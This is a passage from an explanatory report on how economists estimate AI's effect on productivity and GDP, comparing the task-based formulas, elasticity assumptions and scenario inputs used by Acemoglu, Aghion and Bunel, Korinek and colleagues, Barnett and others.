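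The profitable share of 23 percent comes from a 2024 study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, and it applies to US firms at the prices of the time. Using it for a ten-year estimate assumes that AI gets no cheaper over that period. Aghion and Bunel drop that assumption. They combine Svanberg and colleagues' projections of how the share would grow as costs fall with other researchers' finding that computing costs were falling by about 22 percent a year. At that rate, about half of the exposed work becomes profitable to automate within ten years. If costs fall by 50 percent a year, about 80 percent does. Neither paper had cost data for language models, which are cheaper to adopt, so both figures are probably too low for the kind of AI most firms now use.

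The 27 percent saving is the average of the results of two experiments published in 2023. In one, ChatGPT produced a gain of 40 percent for professionals doing writing tasks. In the other, an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer service staff by 14 percent in the first month. Acemoglu left out a third experiment, which found a gain of 56 percent for programmers, because it covered a very narrowly defined task. Aghion and Bunel included it. They also used 25 percent for customer service, because the gain there had grown to about that level after three months. Their average is therefore 40 percent.

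The labour shares differ only because Acemoglu revised his. Aghion and Bunel took their 57 percent from his 2024 draft, while the published paper uses 53.5 percent. The revision also explains why two versions of his estimate are in circulation. The draft's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's blog post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gives a gain of 0.71 percent, which matches 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57.

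Recent commentary still uses the older figure. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares Acemoglu's 0.71 percent over ten years with a Korinek scenario in which growth is 18 percent a year, and calls this a 25-fold difference. The 25-fold figure comes from dividing an annual rate by a ten-year total. If both are expressed as annual rates, the difference is more than 200-fold.

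### The same formula with newer inputs

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator updated in November 2026, lets users enter their own values for the four inputs. It also shows side by side the inputs used by Acemoglu, by Aghion and Bunel, and in the three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues, modest | Korinek and colleagues, substantial | Korinek and colleagues, extreme |
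|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI affects | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving per task | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Period | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |
| Points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

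The second row mixes two definitions. Acemoglu, like Aghion and Bunel, considers where AI would save more than it costs, while Korinek and colleagues measure how much people use it, which also depends on habits, rules and how quickly firms reorganise. The savings also needed converting, because Korinek and colleagues state theirs as logarithms.

The modest scenario's first three inputs and total gain are nearly identical to Acemoglu's, but the gain arrives over six years instead of ten, so it is larger per year. The MIT Stone Center warns that its annual rates apply only within the chosen period.

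OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief changed both the method and the inputs in *Miracle or Myth?* (2024). They replaced the profitable share with likely adoption rates, added up the gains industry by industry and allowed for what industries buy from one another. This produced the 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year in Cunningham's table. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they did the same for 65 US industries and found up to 0.9 points, with the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services.

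### How much AI saves on a task

Newer evidence is most plentiful for the saving per task, but researchers report it in three units. Some report the increase in output per hour and others the reduction in time per task, so a worker who handles 14 percent more customers an hour spends only 12 percent less time on each. Economists often use the natural logarithm of the speed-up, because the logarithms of successive speed-ups can be added together.

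| Evidence or assumption | Time or cost saved | Extra output per hour | Log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service trial, first month | 12% | 14% | 0.13 |
| Acemoglu's input | 27% | 37% | 0.31 |
| Korinek and colleagues, current gain, low | 26% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Korinek and colleagues, current gain, high | 36% | 57% | 0.45 |
| Aghion and Bunel's input | 40% | 67% | 0.51 |
| Conversations with Claude | 80% | 400% | 1.61 |

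Acemoglu's figure is a 2024 estimate based on experiments with models from 2023 and earlier. Korinek and colleagues later reviewed field trials and evidence from firms at the forefront of AI use, and put the current gain per task at 0.30 to 0.45 in logs. Acemoglu's saving of 27 percent per task, about 0.31 in logs, still falls within that range, near the bottom.

The last row comes from a very different kind of evidence. Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory of Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 of its conversations with people and estimate how long a professional would need for each task without AI and how long the person took with it. On these estimates, the tasks would have taken about an hour and a half on average, and AI cut that by 80 percent. Tamkin and McCrory then weighted the gain on each task by its share of US wages and assumed no gain on tasks that did not appear in the sample. They found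 that labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year for ten years if the whole economy adopted the AI of late 2025.

People regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11 percent of wages. METR (2026) multiplies this share by the log of a fivefold speed-up (0.11 × 1.61 = 0.177), which adds 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. Replacing 1.61 with the field-trial range of 0.30 to 0.45 gives only 0.3 to 0.5 points a year.

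The conversation figure is inflated partly because it leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting the result afterwards, and partly because people tend to bring Claude the work it does well. Randomised trials have found time savings of 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, according to Anthropic, and in some cases AI made people slower.

The time estimates are rough. Tamkin and McCrory tested them on 1,000 software tasks with recorded working times. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. That is respectable given that Claude saw only a title and a short description. But the test covers only work done without AI, and nobody checked how long the Claude users took.

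METR gives a less obvious reason why time savings measured from AI conversations can overstate the savings on a whole task. What the job database calls a task, such as preparing reports and memos, is a group of different kinds of work. Suppose an assistant spends ten hours a week on documents, and Claude can do two of those hours of work five times as fast. Her ten hours shrink to 8.4, a gain of 0.17 in logs. Someone who looked only at her conversations with Claude would record a gain of 1.61, the log of five, and apply it to all ten hours.

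This could explain the entire difference between the two kinds of evidence. If the fivefold speed-up applied to 33 to 45 percent of the hours that people used to spend on a task, the average gain would be 0.30 to 0.45, as in the field trials.

People also change what they do when AI speeds up some tasks. METR calls a project that someone takes on only because AI has cut the time it takes a "Cadillac task". In one of METR's examples, a software engineer splits her time evenly between documents, which take one hour each, and code changes, which take five. AI cuts the code changes to one hour. Her productivity rises by 67 percent measured on her old mix of work, and by 200 percent measured on her new mix, which includes five times as many code changes. The value of what she produces rises by 124 percent if documents and code changes matter equally to her. Records of AI use reflect the new mix,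 so estimates based on them tend to overstate the gain in value.

Field trials take time to run and publish, so they describe older models. Their range is still the better starting point for Hulten's theorem, because the theorem uses the average saving over all the work in a category. It is unclear whether that average will rise towards the conversation figure, and the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues differ on this. The gain stays at 0.30 in the modest scenario, reaches 0.45 by 2030 in the substantial one, and reaches 0.80 in the extreme one, which is half of what Tamkin and McCrory found.

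### Harder tasks, better machines and new products

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent may be too high. The early trials mostly covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn because they have a clear right answer. AI Frontiers gives computing a tax return and transcribing audio as examples. Diagnosing a cough or choosing whom to hire depends on many details of the case, and it may never become clear whether the decision was correct. Without correct answers to learn from, an AI system can at best copy what people usually do, so it saves less. Allowing for such tasks lowers Acemoglu's estimate to less than 0.53 percent.

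Acemoglu's adjustment for task difficulty lowers his estimate by only a fifth. The difficulty argument matters more as a reason to keep the inputs low for a whole decade, which critics dispute. According to AI Frontiers, Korinek sees difficulty as a continuous scale, with AI continuing to master harder tasks. The results of Mertens and colleagues fit gradual progress, but their written examples supplied most of the context that Acemoglu argues AI will lack in real jobs.

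Other critics object that the formula counts each saving only once. An AI system that takes over a task this year may do it more cheaply every year after that. Jones and Tonetti think most of the benefit of past automation came from these later savings. In their model, firms hand a task to a machine as soon as the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people do.

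Their abstract puts that difference at 3 percentage points a year or more. In Acemoglu's calculation, AI takes on work whose wages equal 2.46 percent of GDP. If the cost of this work fell by an extra 3 percent a year, TFP growth would rise by about 0.07 points a year, as much as the original saving adds. The 3 percent is a rough figure, and the work would have to keep its share of GDP, but a ten-year estimate that leaves out this effect could easily be too low by half. AI may also differ from earlier machines because it can become much cheaper than a worker almost overnight, in which case the switch does save money.

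The formula also covers only work that exists today, so it misses output from any new products or jobs that AI creates. Acemoglu accepts this in principle but doubts that anyone can yet put a number on it. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he asks, "Where will the new tasks for humans with generative AI come from?" He adds that some new tasks, such as designing algorithms that manipulate people online, may do more harm than good.

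Faster research could matter more than any of this, because new ideas raise productivity throughout the economy. Aghion and Bunel leave it out of their estimate, so they say the estimate could be seen as a lower bound. But they also say the few large companies that control the data and computing power AI needs could slow growth by keeping out new firms, as Aghion and Bunel think happened after the internet boom of the late 1990s.

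### Where the multiplication stops being reliable

Hulten's theorem is a first-order result. It uses each activity's share of GDP before the change, and large savings alter those shares. In the economy with ten bookkeepers, suppose AI did all the bookkeeping at no cost. If people wanted no more bookkeeping than before, the ten workers would move to other jobs and output would rise by 11 percent, since 100 people would be doing those jobs instead of 90. The theorem with percentage savings gives 10 percent, which is close. With log gains it gives an infinite increase, because the logarithm of the speed-up has no limit. The two versions give nearly the same answer when savings are small, but the gap widens as savings grow.

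Korinek and colleagues therefore use the product of the four inputs only to explain their model, and calculate the results with an exact equation. In their substantial scenario, the product is 0.032 and the exact result is 0.029. In their extreme scenario, the product is 0.144 and the exact result is about 0.122. The product overstates the gain because they assume that tasks make up a smaller share of spending as their prices fall, which is an assumption about how readily one task replaces another.

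These errors of 10 to 20 percent are small compared with a tenfold disagreement about inputs. The error is larger for the gain from Claude conversations. If AI is used on 11 percent of work and the log gain is 1.61, multiplying the inputs gives a TFP gain of 0.106, while the exact equation gives 0.074.

The theorem also requires an efficient economy, where the freed bookkeeper moves to work of equal value. If she stays unemployed, total output does not rise. If high taxes or a monopoly had kept employment too low in her old line of work, the economy loses something when she leaves it.

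Even within a single job, saved time may be wasted. The economist Alex Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that a developer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for colleagues to review it. Work that AI does not help with may take longer, because there is more AI output to deal with.

Some of the largest gains from past technologies came from reorganising work, and a formula based on existing tasks cannot include those gains. According to Aghion and Bunel, early electric factories gained little from electricity because they kept the layout of water-powered mills, with machines lined up along one central shaft. Around the 1910s, small motors let each machine run independently, so factory owners could rearrange the floor into assembly lines.

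Because of this, Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect without the formula, by assuming that AI will raise productivity growth as much as an earlier technology did. Labour productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8 to 3.1 percent a year in the 1920s, the decade of electrification. In the United States it rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent during the computer and internet boom that began in the mid-1990s. If AI has a similar effect, it would add between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for about a decade. This method includes the gains from reorganisation, but it also counts everything else that sped up growth in those years as an effect of electricity or computers.

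### From TFP to GDP

The formula gives a gain in TFP. The standard long-run rule for converting this to GDP is to divide by the labour share, which assumes that capital ends up growing as fast as output. With a labour share of 60 percent, Acemoglu's 0.66 percent becomes a GDP gain of 1.1 percent over ten years, and Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points a year become about 1.1 points a year. This annual figure is within the range from Aghion and Bunel's historical comparison, which they measured in labour productivity.

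Capital may respond more or less than the rule assumes. Acemoglu's GDP estimates include 0.9 percent, from his Goldman Sachs interview, and a range of 1.1 to 1.6 percent reported by MIT, all compatible with the same TFP gain of 0.66 percent. Under the identity, with a capital share of 40 percent, a GDP gain of 0.9 percent requires 0.6 percent more capital, and a gain of 1.6 percent requires about 2.4 percent more. With no additional capital, GDP would rise by only 0.66 percent.

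The rule also assumes that the labour share stays constant, which is doubtful if AI replaces workers. The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues show how much this matters:

| Scenario for 2030 | TFP gain | GDP gain from the rule | GDP gain in the model | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 59.4% |
| Substantial | 3.1% | 5.2% | 8.3% | 56.1% |
| Extreme | 13.4% | 22% | 32.4% | 45.2% |

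When AI takes over a task instead of making the worker faster at it, the firm replaces her labor with computers, so the economy uses more capital for each unit of output. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock ends up 13.8 percent larger than it would be without AI, and GDP 8.3 percent larger. The split between automation and augmentation therefore affects GDP even though it doesn't change the TFP gain. Converting a TFP estimate into GDP growth requires knowing how much of the AI use is automation, which is not one of the formula's four inputs.

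## The elasticity of substitution and the limits set by remaining human work

Hulten's theorem works while cost savings are small. Once AI makes some tasks many times cheaper, total output depends on how easily those tasks can substitute for the ones that stay expensive. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). Two scenarios with identical AI can differ threefold in annual growth because they use different values of σ.

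Suppose a household drinks ten cups of tea and ten of coffee a week, at $1 a cup, and the price of tea halves. The ratio of tea to coffee then rises by a factor of 2^σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is 2, the household drinks four cups of tea for every cup of coffee, and tea's share of the bill rises from a half to two thirds. If σ is 1, it drinks two cups of tea for every cup of coffee, and the share stays at a half. If σ is 0.5, it drinks 1.4 cups of tea for every cup of coffee, and tea's share falls to 41 percent. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of about 0, because people buy them in pairs whatever their relative price.

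Whatever becomes cheaper therefore takes a shrinking share of spending if the elasticity is below one and a growing share if it is above one. When the share shrinks, further improvements matter less and less. Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI gives a historical example of each case. Farming produced most of the output of many pre-industrial societies, but shrank to 1 or 2 percent of US GDP as machines took over the work. In Britain's Industrial Revolution, powered looms and spinning machines made cloth cheaper, and the textile industry grew into a key part of the economy.

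To apply this to work, economists treat total output as an average of the output of all tasks, and σ sets what kind of average it is. If AI improves a share x of tasks, and each of those produces b while each of the others produces a, the constant-elasticity production function is

Y = [(1 − x) × a^((σ−1)/σ) + x × b^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

With a very large σ, this is the ordinary average. At σ = 1, where the formula would divide by zero, its limit is the geometric mean, and at σ = 0.5 it is the harmonic mean. As σ approaches 0, output approaches the smaller of a and b. The lower σ is, the more the scarce tasks determine the result. A weak link is a task that holds back total output because plenty of everything else cannot replace it. The idea goes back to the economist Michael Kremer, who named his model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

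### The output multiple

Suppose workers are the only input, their total hours are fixed, and AI makes them λ times as productive on a share x of tasks. Employers then move hours between tasks until an extra hour adds the same amount of output in every task. With the production function above, each improved task then gets λ^(σ−1) times as many hours as each unimproved one.

Let D = (1 − x) + xλ^(σ−1). Since total hours are fixed, each unimproved task gets 1/D of its old hours and produces 1/D of its old output. Each improved task gets λ^(σ−1)/D of its old hours, and because each hour produces λ times as much, its output is λ^σ/D. Putting these two amounts into the production function gives the multiple by which total output rises:

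M = [(1 − x) + xλ^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

The following table assumes that AI makes 30 percent of tasks ten times as productive over ten years. The last column shows the multiple if AI instead became infinitely productive at those tasks.

| Elasticity between tasks | Output multiple | Compounded growth over ten years, % a year | Multiple with infinite productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.37 | 3.2 | 1.43 |
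| 0.3 | 1.48 | 4.0 | 1.66 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 4.7 | 2.04 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 7.2 | no limit |
| 2 | 3.7 | 14.0 | no limit |

These rates are in addition to growth without AI. The scenario assumes that output per hour rises by 900 percent, far more than the gains of about 35 to 57 percent found in field trials.

At one end of the table, where σ is 0.5, each improved task needs only about a third as many hours as an unimproved one, so workers move out of the tasks AI does well. At the other end, where σ is 2, workers move into those tasks, and each gets ten times as many hours as an unimproved one because customers want much more of what has become cheaper.

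The row for σ = 1 is the same calculation as Hulten's theorem with log gains, which gives 0.3 × ln 10 = 0.69, the logarithm of 2.0. Multiplying the inputs overstates the gain in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues because the product is the formula's result for σ = 1, while their exact figure matches σ = 0.5.

With an elasticity below one, extending AI to more tasks raises output more than improving it at the tasks it already does. At σ = 0.5, a tenfold gain on 30 percent of tasks raises output to 1.58 times its initial level. Making that gain infinite raises the multiple to 2.04, while extending the tenfold gain to 60 percent of tasks raises it to 2.9.

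### Ceilings for software and for cognitive work

Discussions of AI and growth, including Barak's, often use a simpler ceiling of 1/(1 − x), where x is the share of GDP that is automated. If software is 2 percent of GDP, automating all of it multiplies GDP by at most 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 percent. If cognitive work is 30 percent of GDP, about half of what workers earn, the ceiling is 1/0.7, a gain of about 43 percent (Barak rounds down to 42). Spread over a decade, these gains add about 0.2 percent a year for software and 3.6 percent a year for cognitive work.

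This ceiling holds only for one elasticity, and only if nobody changes jobs. Jones and Tonetti derive the general version, in which the unimproved tasks keep the same people and machines as before:

ceiling = (1/(1 − x))^(σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is one, so the ceiling is 1/(1 − x). If workers can move to the remaining tasks, the exponent is 1/(1 − σ), which multiplies the ceiling by another 1/(1 − x) because the same people have fewer tasks to do. At x = 0.3, for example, they have only 70 percent of the tasks and can put 1/0.7 times as many hours into each.

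| Elasticity between tasks | Software (2% of GDP), nobody moves | Cognitive work (30%), nobody moves | Cognitive work (30%), workers move freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +17% | +66% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +43% | +104% |
| 0.75 | +6% | +192% | +316% |

The last column assumes labour is the only input to production. Displaced office workers would also need tools, vehicles and buildings in their new jobs, so the actual gain would be smaller until investment caught up.

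Some of this movement happens inside a single job. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Joshua Gans describes a model he built with Avi Goldfarb in which a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several essential tasks. A radiologist who no longer sorts routine scans can spend longer on difficult diagnoses, and a lawyer freed from reviewing documents can take more care over the rest of a case. Because workers then do the remaining tasks better, AI raises output by more than the value of the time it saves. The gain depends on how much the extra time improves the remaining work, and a tenth hour on a diagnosis may add very little.

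### Benjamin Jones's model of research

Barak's ceiling comes from a simplified version of the model in Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). (Tonetti's co-author is a different economist, Charles Jones.) In the model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between tasks done by people and tasks done by machines, and the rate of progress is a weak-link average of what all the tasks produce. In the main example this average is the harmonic mean, so σ is 0.5. If two equally important inputs both start at 1 and one becomes unlimited, their geometric mean grows without limit, but their harmonic mean never exceeds 2.

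The laboratory can shift its budget towards the tasks that hold it back, so the rate of progress rises by the multiple M, where x is the machines' share of research spending. That share is about a third, so infinitely productive research machines would speed up progress by a factor of 2.25. Barak's simplification, in which the laboratory doesn't shift its budget, would give 1.5. But much of that third goes on buildings, microscopes and particle accelerators. If AI could do only half of the work that the whole third pays for, infinitely productive AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.44.

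Much larger gains require AI to take over work that people do now. In the same example, infinitely productive machines would make progress four times as fast if they also took over a quarter of the human research tasks, and 225 times as fast if they took over 90 percent. A tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over about half of these tasks, however good it is at them.

Jones supports his choice of σ with his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated how the contributions of research team members combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found an elasticity below one in every field and of about 0.5 in the median one. The study measured differences between people, so Jones has to assume that people and machines combine in the same way. He also argues that inverting the matrix for one large regression would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a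 minute, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. This is good evidence that calculation was never the only thing holding economists back, but weaker evidence about AI systems that can also choose the question, find the data and write up the result, because those systems would increase x as well as λ.

Jones adds that the bottlenecks probably apply at two levels. Weak links within each field slow its progress, and slow fields then hold back the whole economy, because people still need what those fields produce.

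### Three elasticities that people confuse

The symbol σ can refer to the elasticity of three kinds of substitution, but only the elasticity between tasks belongs in the formula for M. A hospital substitutes between tasks when it does more scans and fewer bedside visits. It substitutes between capital and labour when it buys more equipment and hires fewer staff. It substitutes between AI and a person on the same task when it has AI read a scan that a radiologist would otherwise have read.

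Few researchers have directly measured the elasticity of substitution between tasks. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a set of slides from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti used 0.5, citing Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2022) and Alwyn Young (2025). Anders Humlum's research on Danish manufacturers that adopted robots points to a similar value. By March, Jones and Tonetti had lowered the value to 0.3, which cuts the gain from perfectly automating a third of GDP from 50 percent to less than 20. *Burning the Bridge* (2026), a model of countries that import AI services, lets the elasticity vary but includes no empirical estimate of it.

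Ariel Burstein and co-authors found elasticities above one for substitution between occupations, which are bundles of tasks, rather than between single tasks. It may be easier for customers and firms to switch between occupations than for a firm to do without one step of a process. The estimates still matter here because an economy that cannot replace a task within one product may be able to switch to a different product.

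Economists have studied the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour for decades. Jones and Tonetti cite a review by Gechert and colleagues (2022) with a mean estimate of 0.3, Oberfield and Raval's (2021) estimates of 0.5 to 0.7, and Young's of 0.4 to 0.5. They treat these figures as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them for tasks that machines already do, and they also give machines some new tasks. Estimates of substitution between capital and labour include both responses, while the elasticity between tasks covers only the first. By this reasoning, if the review's mean of 0.3 is right, the value of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the elasticity between tasks is the highest consistent with the data.

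They also report that the share of US private business income going to information technology rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although computing power has grown enormously. Farming followed the same pattern, which fits an elasticity below one. The figures come from statistics published in 2024, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI data centres, which may have reversed the decline.

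Jones and Tonetti assume that AI and a person are perfect substitutes on the same task, so the firm picks whichever is cheaper. This is compatible with an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks, because substitution within a task determines how much work AI takes over (x in the formula), while substitution between tasks determines how much that raises output. Setting σ, the elasticity between tasks, to 10 because AI is an excellent substitute for a programmer counts AI's ability twice and leaves out the weak links.

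Some economists skip the tasks and use a single elasticity between AI and labour as a whole, which mixes the two kinds of substitution. In Yango's *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI replaces people in tasks it can automate but raises the demand for labour overall, so wages rise unless the combined elasticity passes a threshold well above standard estimates. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models labour markets in developing economies, uses a range from 0.8 to 1.6 because nobody has estimated the elasticity for Latin America. The range includes one, so cheaper AI could either raise or lower firms' demand for workers. Stevens's *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of whether firms are replacing workers with AI, describes the evidence on how businesses' AI spending affects employment as limited.

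### Barnett's calculation from the pandemic

Barnett argues for a much higher elasticity, at least between remote and on-site work. He calculated for Epoch AI how US GDP would change if AI could do all remote work, which he puts at 34 percent of tasks. He uses a constant-elasticity production function with two inputs, remote and on-site workers, and multiplies the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000, which would take tens of billions of digital workers. He estimates that ten billion of them would need computing power equal to about 250 million Nvidia H100 chips.

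His lowest elasticity is 0.5 and his highest is 10. With a thousandfold increase in remote workers, the production function gives the following multiples.

| Elasticity between remote and on-site work | Displaced workers who move to on-site work | Output multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | half | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | all | 2.3 |
| 10 | none | about 300 |

Barnett assumes that half of the displaced workers move. He describes his results as a doubling of GDP in the pessimistic case and a more than tenfold increase in the optimistic case, which he finds more likely. If these gains arrived over a decade, GDP would grow by more than 7 percent a year in the pessimistic case and more than 25 percent in the optimistic one. The full 300-fold increase would require growth of 77 percent a year over the same period.

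Barnett's main evidence for a high elasticity comes from the pandemic. In 2020 about a third of US workers switched to remote work, and GDP fell by about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, partly because millions of people stopped working altogether. If remote work were a poor substitute for on-site work, he reasons, output should have fallen much further. He also fitted the production function to US data since 2008 and got an elasticity of 12.9, though he advises against taking the exact number seriously.

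The pandemic is a poor test of this elasticity. A lawyer who reviews contracts from home is doing the same task as before in a different place, but a scenario with a thousand times as many remote workers depends on whether many more contract reviews can make up for a shortage of nurses and roofers. Critics of the calculation add that the jobs that went remote were the ones best suited to it, so their success is weak evidence about the jobs that stayed on site. The government also spent heavily to support the economy in 2020, which kept GDP up for reasons unrelated to remote work. Both problems push the estimate upwards.

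Barnett gives another possible explanation for the mild fall in GDP: people could always have done much of their work remotely, and went to the office for a small gain in productivity. He thinks his conclusion still holds, since a larger share of remote work means more for AI to automate. The effect would still be large, but much smaller than in his optimistic case. If half of all work were remote and the elasticity were 0.5, output could rise at most fourfold, even if every displaced worker moved to an on-site job.

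He also uses estimates of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers as a proxy. A review of 682 such estimates found most between 1 and 3, and its correction for publication bias suggests a value near 4. These figures measure how employers respond to modest changes in the supply of graduates. Graduates are also a rough stand-in for remote workers, since surgeons and teachers have degrees and mostly work on site.

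The lower figure of 0.5 is no better supported. Barnett takes it from studies of how consumers choose between food and everything else, reasoning that few things are harder to replace than food. But production can be less flexible than consumer spending. Some estimates of how easily industries can replace one purchased input with another are close to zero. With an elasticity that low, the gain from automating remote work would come almost entirely from displaced workers moving to other jobs.

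### Whether past estimates hold for much larger changes

A constant-elasticity function assumes that σ stays the same however far the economy moves from its starting point. Economists choose it because it is convenient and fits small changes well. A thousandfold increase in remote workers is so far outside the data that the projected effect on GDP depends mostly on this assumption.

In a hypothetical economy that sells only entertainment, half of sales come from streaming and half from theatres. Streaming uses three hours of remote work for every hour on site, and theatre uses one for every three. Neither business can replace one kind of hour with the other, but customers switch between the two businesses with an elasticity of 10. If remote work gets slightly cheaper, customers move towards streaming, and an economist who measured the response would find an elasticity of 2.5 between remote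 and on-site work. Holding that value constant would imply that a hundredfold increase in remote work alone raises output 35-fold, but output could never exceed 1.85 times its starting level. By the time remote work has tripled, nearly everyone streams, so few customers are left to switch and the supply of on-site hours limits output.

*AI and Scale* (2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco working paper, reports a similar decline in the elasticity, using a model of computer vision automation fitted to real costs. A firm pays a fixed cost to train a system and a small cost for each use, so automation is profitable only for firms with enough of the same task. The model projects that 23 percent of US firms, with 60 percent of employment, will use the technology by 2035. As adoption spreads, the elasticity between labour and AI falls from above one to below one, and labour's share of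 income first shrinks and then recovers. An estimate made early in adoption would therefore greatly overstate how well this technology can replace labour later.

The elasticity between capital and labour could also rise. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, accept that it is not above one today, which is why growth has so far depended on technology that makes workers more productive. If AI lets machines replace people closely enough to push it above one, the supply of workers no longer limits growth. Machines can build more machines, growth speeds up sharply and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Estimates from the past century cannot rule this out, because no machine in that period could do most of what people do.

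Both of these possibilities are easier to judge in terms of tasks. The elasticity between tasks may well stay low while AI takes over more of them, and the elasticity between capital and labour would then rise because x had grown. History partly supports this. Jones and Tonetti calculated that if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over another task, US private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth. The result depends on ChatGPT's estimates of past automation and on σ. The loss is 57 percent with σ at 0.1 and 134 percent with σ at 0.5, the value in their January slides. A loss of 134 percent would mean that productivity would have fallen for seventy years, which is hard to believe and suggests a problem with the method, the elasticity or the automation data.

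Tasks may also be less separable than the formula requires. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a series of steps, where the gain from AI depends on whether the steps it can do are next to each other. AI that can do steps two, three and four can run them as one chain, but if it can do only steps two, four and six, a person has to take over after each one. The paper also finds that people are more likely to hand a step to AI if AI also does the neighbouring steps. Two jobs with the same x can therefore have quite different gains, and a small increase in what AI can do may have a large effect if it joins two chains.

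Jones and Tonetti also consider a future in which AI can do 95 percent of tasks infinitely well and people always do the rest, such as rewiring old buildings or looking after patients. With the same labour on those remaining tasks as before, output would be 3.6 times as high if σ is 0.3 and 20 times as high if it is 0.5. Moving everyone else into the remaining 5 percent could multiply output by up to 20 again, if they can learn to do that work.

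## From productivity to output: a worked model of the United States in 2030

The ceilings in the last section show what a fixed amount of labour and capital could produce. GDP also depends on how much labour and capital the economy uses. In Korinek and colleagues' model of the United States, extra capital adds more to GDP by 2030 than higher productivity does.

### AI as extra workers

A common shortcut treats AI as an increase in the workforce. It uses the Cobb-Douglas production function,

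Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

where Y is output, K capital, L labour and A the level of TFP. The exponents are the capital and labour shares, so this is the growth-accounting identity with shares that never change.

The US has about 160 million workers. If AI did the work of 10 million more people and the capital stock stayed the same, labour would rise by 6.25 percent and GDP by about 4 percent, since 1.0625^0.6 is 1.037.

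| Extra AI workers | GDP gain, capital fixed | GDP gain, capital grows as fast as labour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 4% | 6% |
| 50 million | 18% | 31% |
| 160 million | 52% | 100% |

If capital is fixed, the newcomers share the existing buildings and equipment, so each adds less output than the average worker produces. If investment keeps up, output per worker stays the same and GDP grows as fast as the workforce. For a workforce that doubles over ten years, the two columns imply annual GDP growth 4.2 points higher with capital fixed and 6.9 points higher if investment keeps up.

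Neither column is realistic. AI workers run on chips, so capital has to grow at least a little. Barnett estimates that 10 million AI workers would need only 250,000 H100 chips. Everything else that more work requires, such as laboratories, vehicles and factory space, would take longer to supply.

Extra people can also do any kind of work, while AI can do only some. Suppose AI can do 30 percent of tasks, the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, and people can switch freely between tasks. The first 69 million AI workers then add as much to GDP as the same number of extra people would, because they take over the tasks AI can do and the 48 million people who used to do those tasks move to the rest. After that, nobody is left to move, so additional AI workers only produce more of what is already plentiful.

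| Extra AI workers, capital fixed | GDP gain if AI can do every task | GDP gain if AI can do 30% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 18% | 18% |
| 160 million | 52% | 39% |
| 1.6 billion | 322% | 52% |
| Unlimited | no limit | 53% |

Counting AI workers is therefore a reasonable guide only while there are few of them and people can change jobs easily. The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* that AI is partly more labour, partly more capital and partly higher TFP, but that none of these describes it well. A model built from tasks can include all three.

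### Five inputs

Korinek and colleagues simulate the US economy month by month from 2024 to the start of 2030. In their model, AI directly affects only the tasks of cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of workers. It affects everyone else, including electricians and cooks, only through changes in the rest of the economy.

Each scenario has five inputs: the share of tasks that AI affects, diffusion, the gain per task, the share of AI use that is automation (the automation share), and the number of new tasks for people for every task AI automates.

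| Input, start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion across those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Extra output per hour where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Automation share | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
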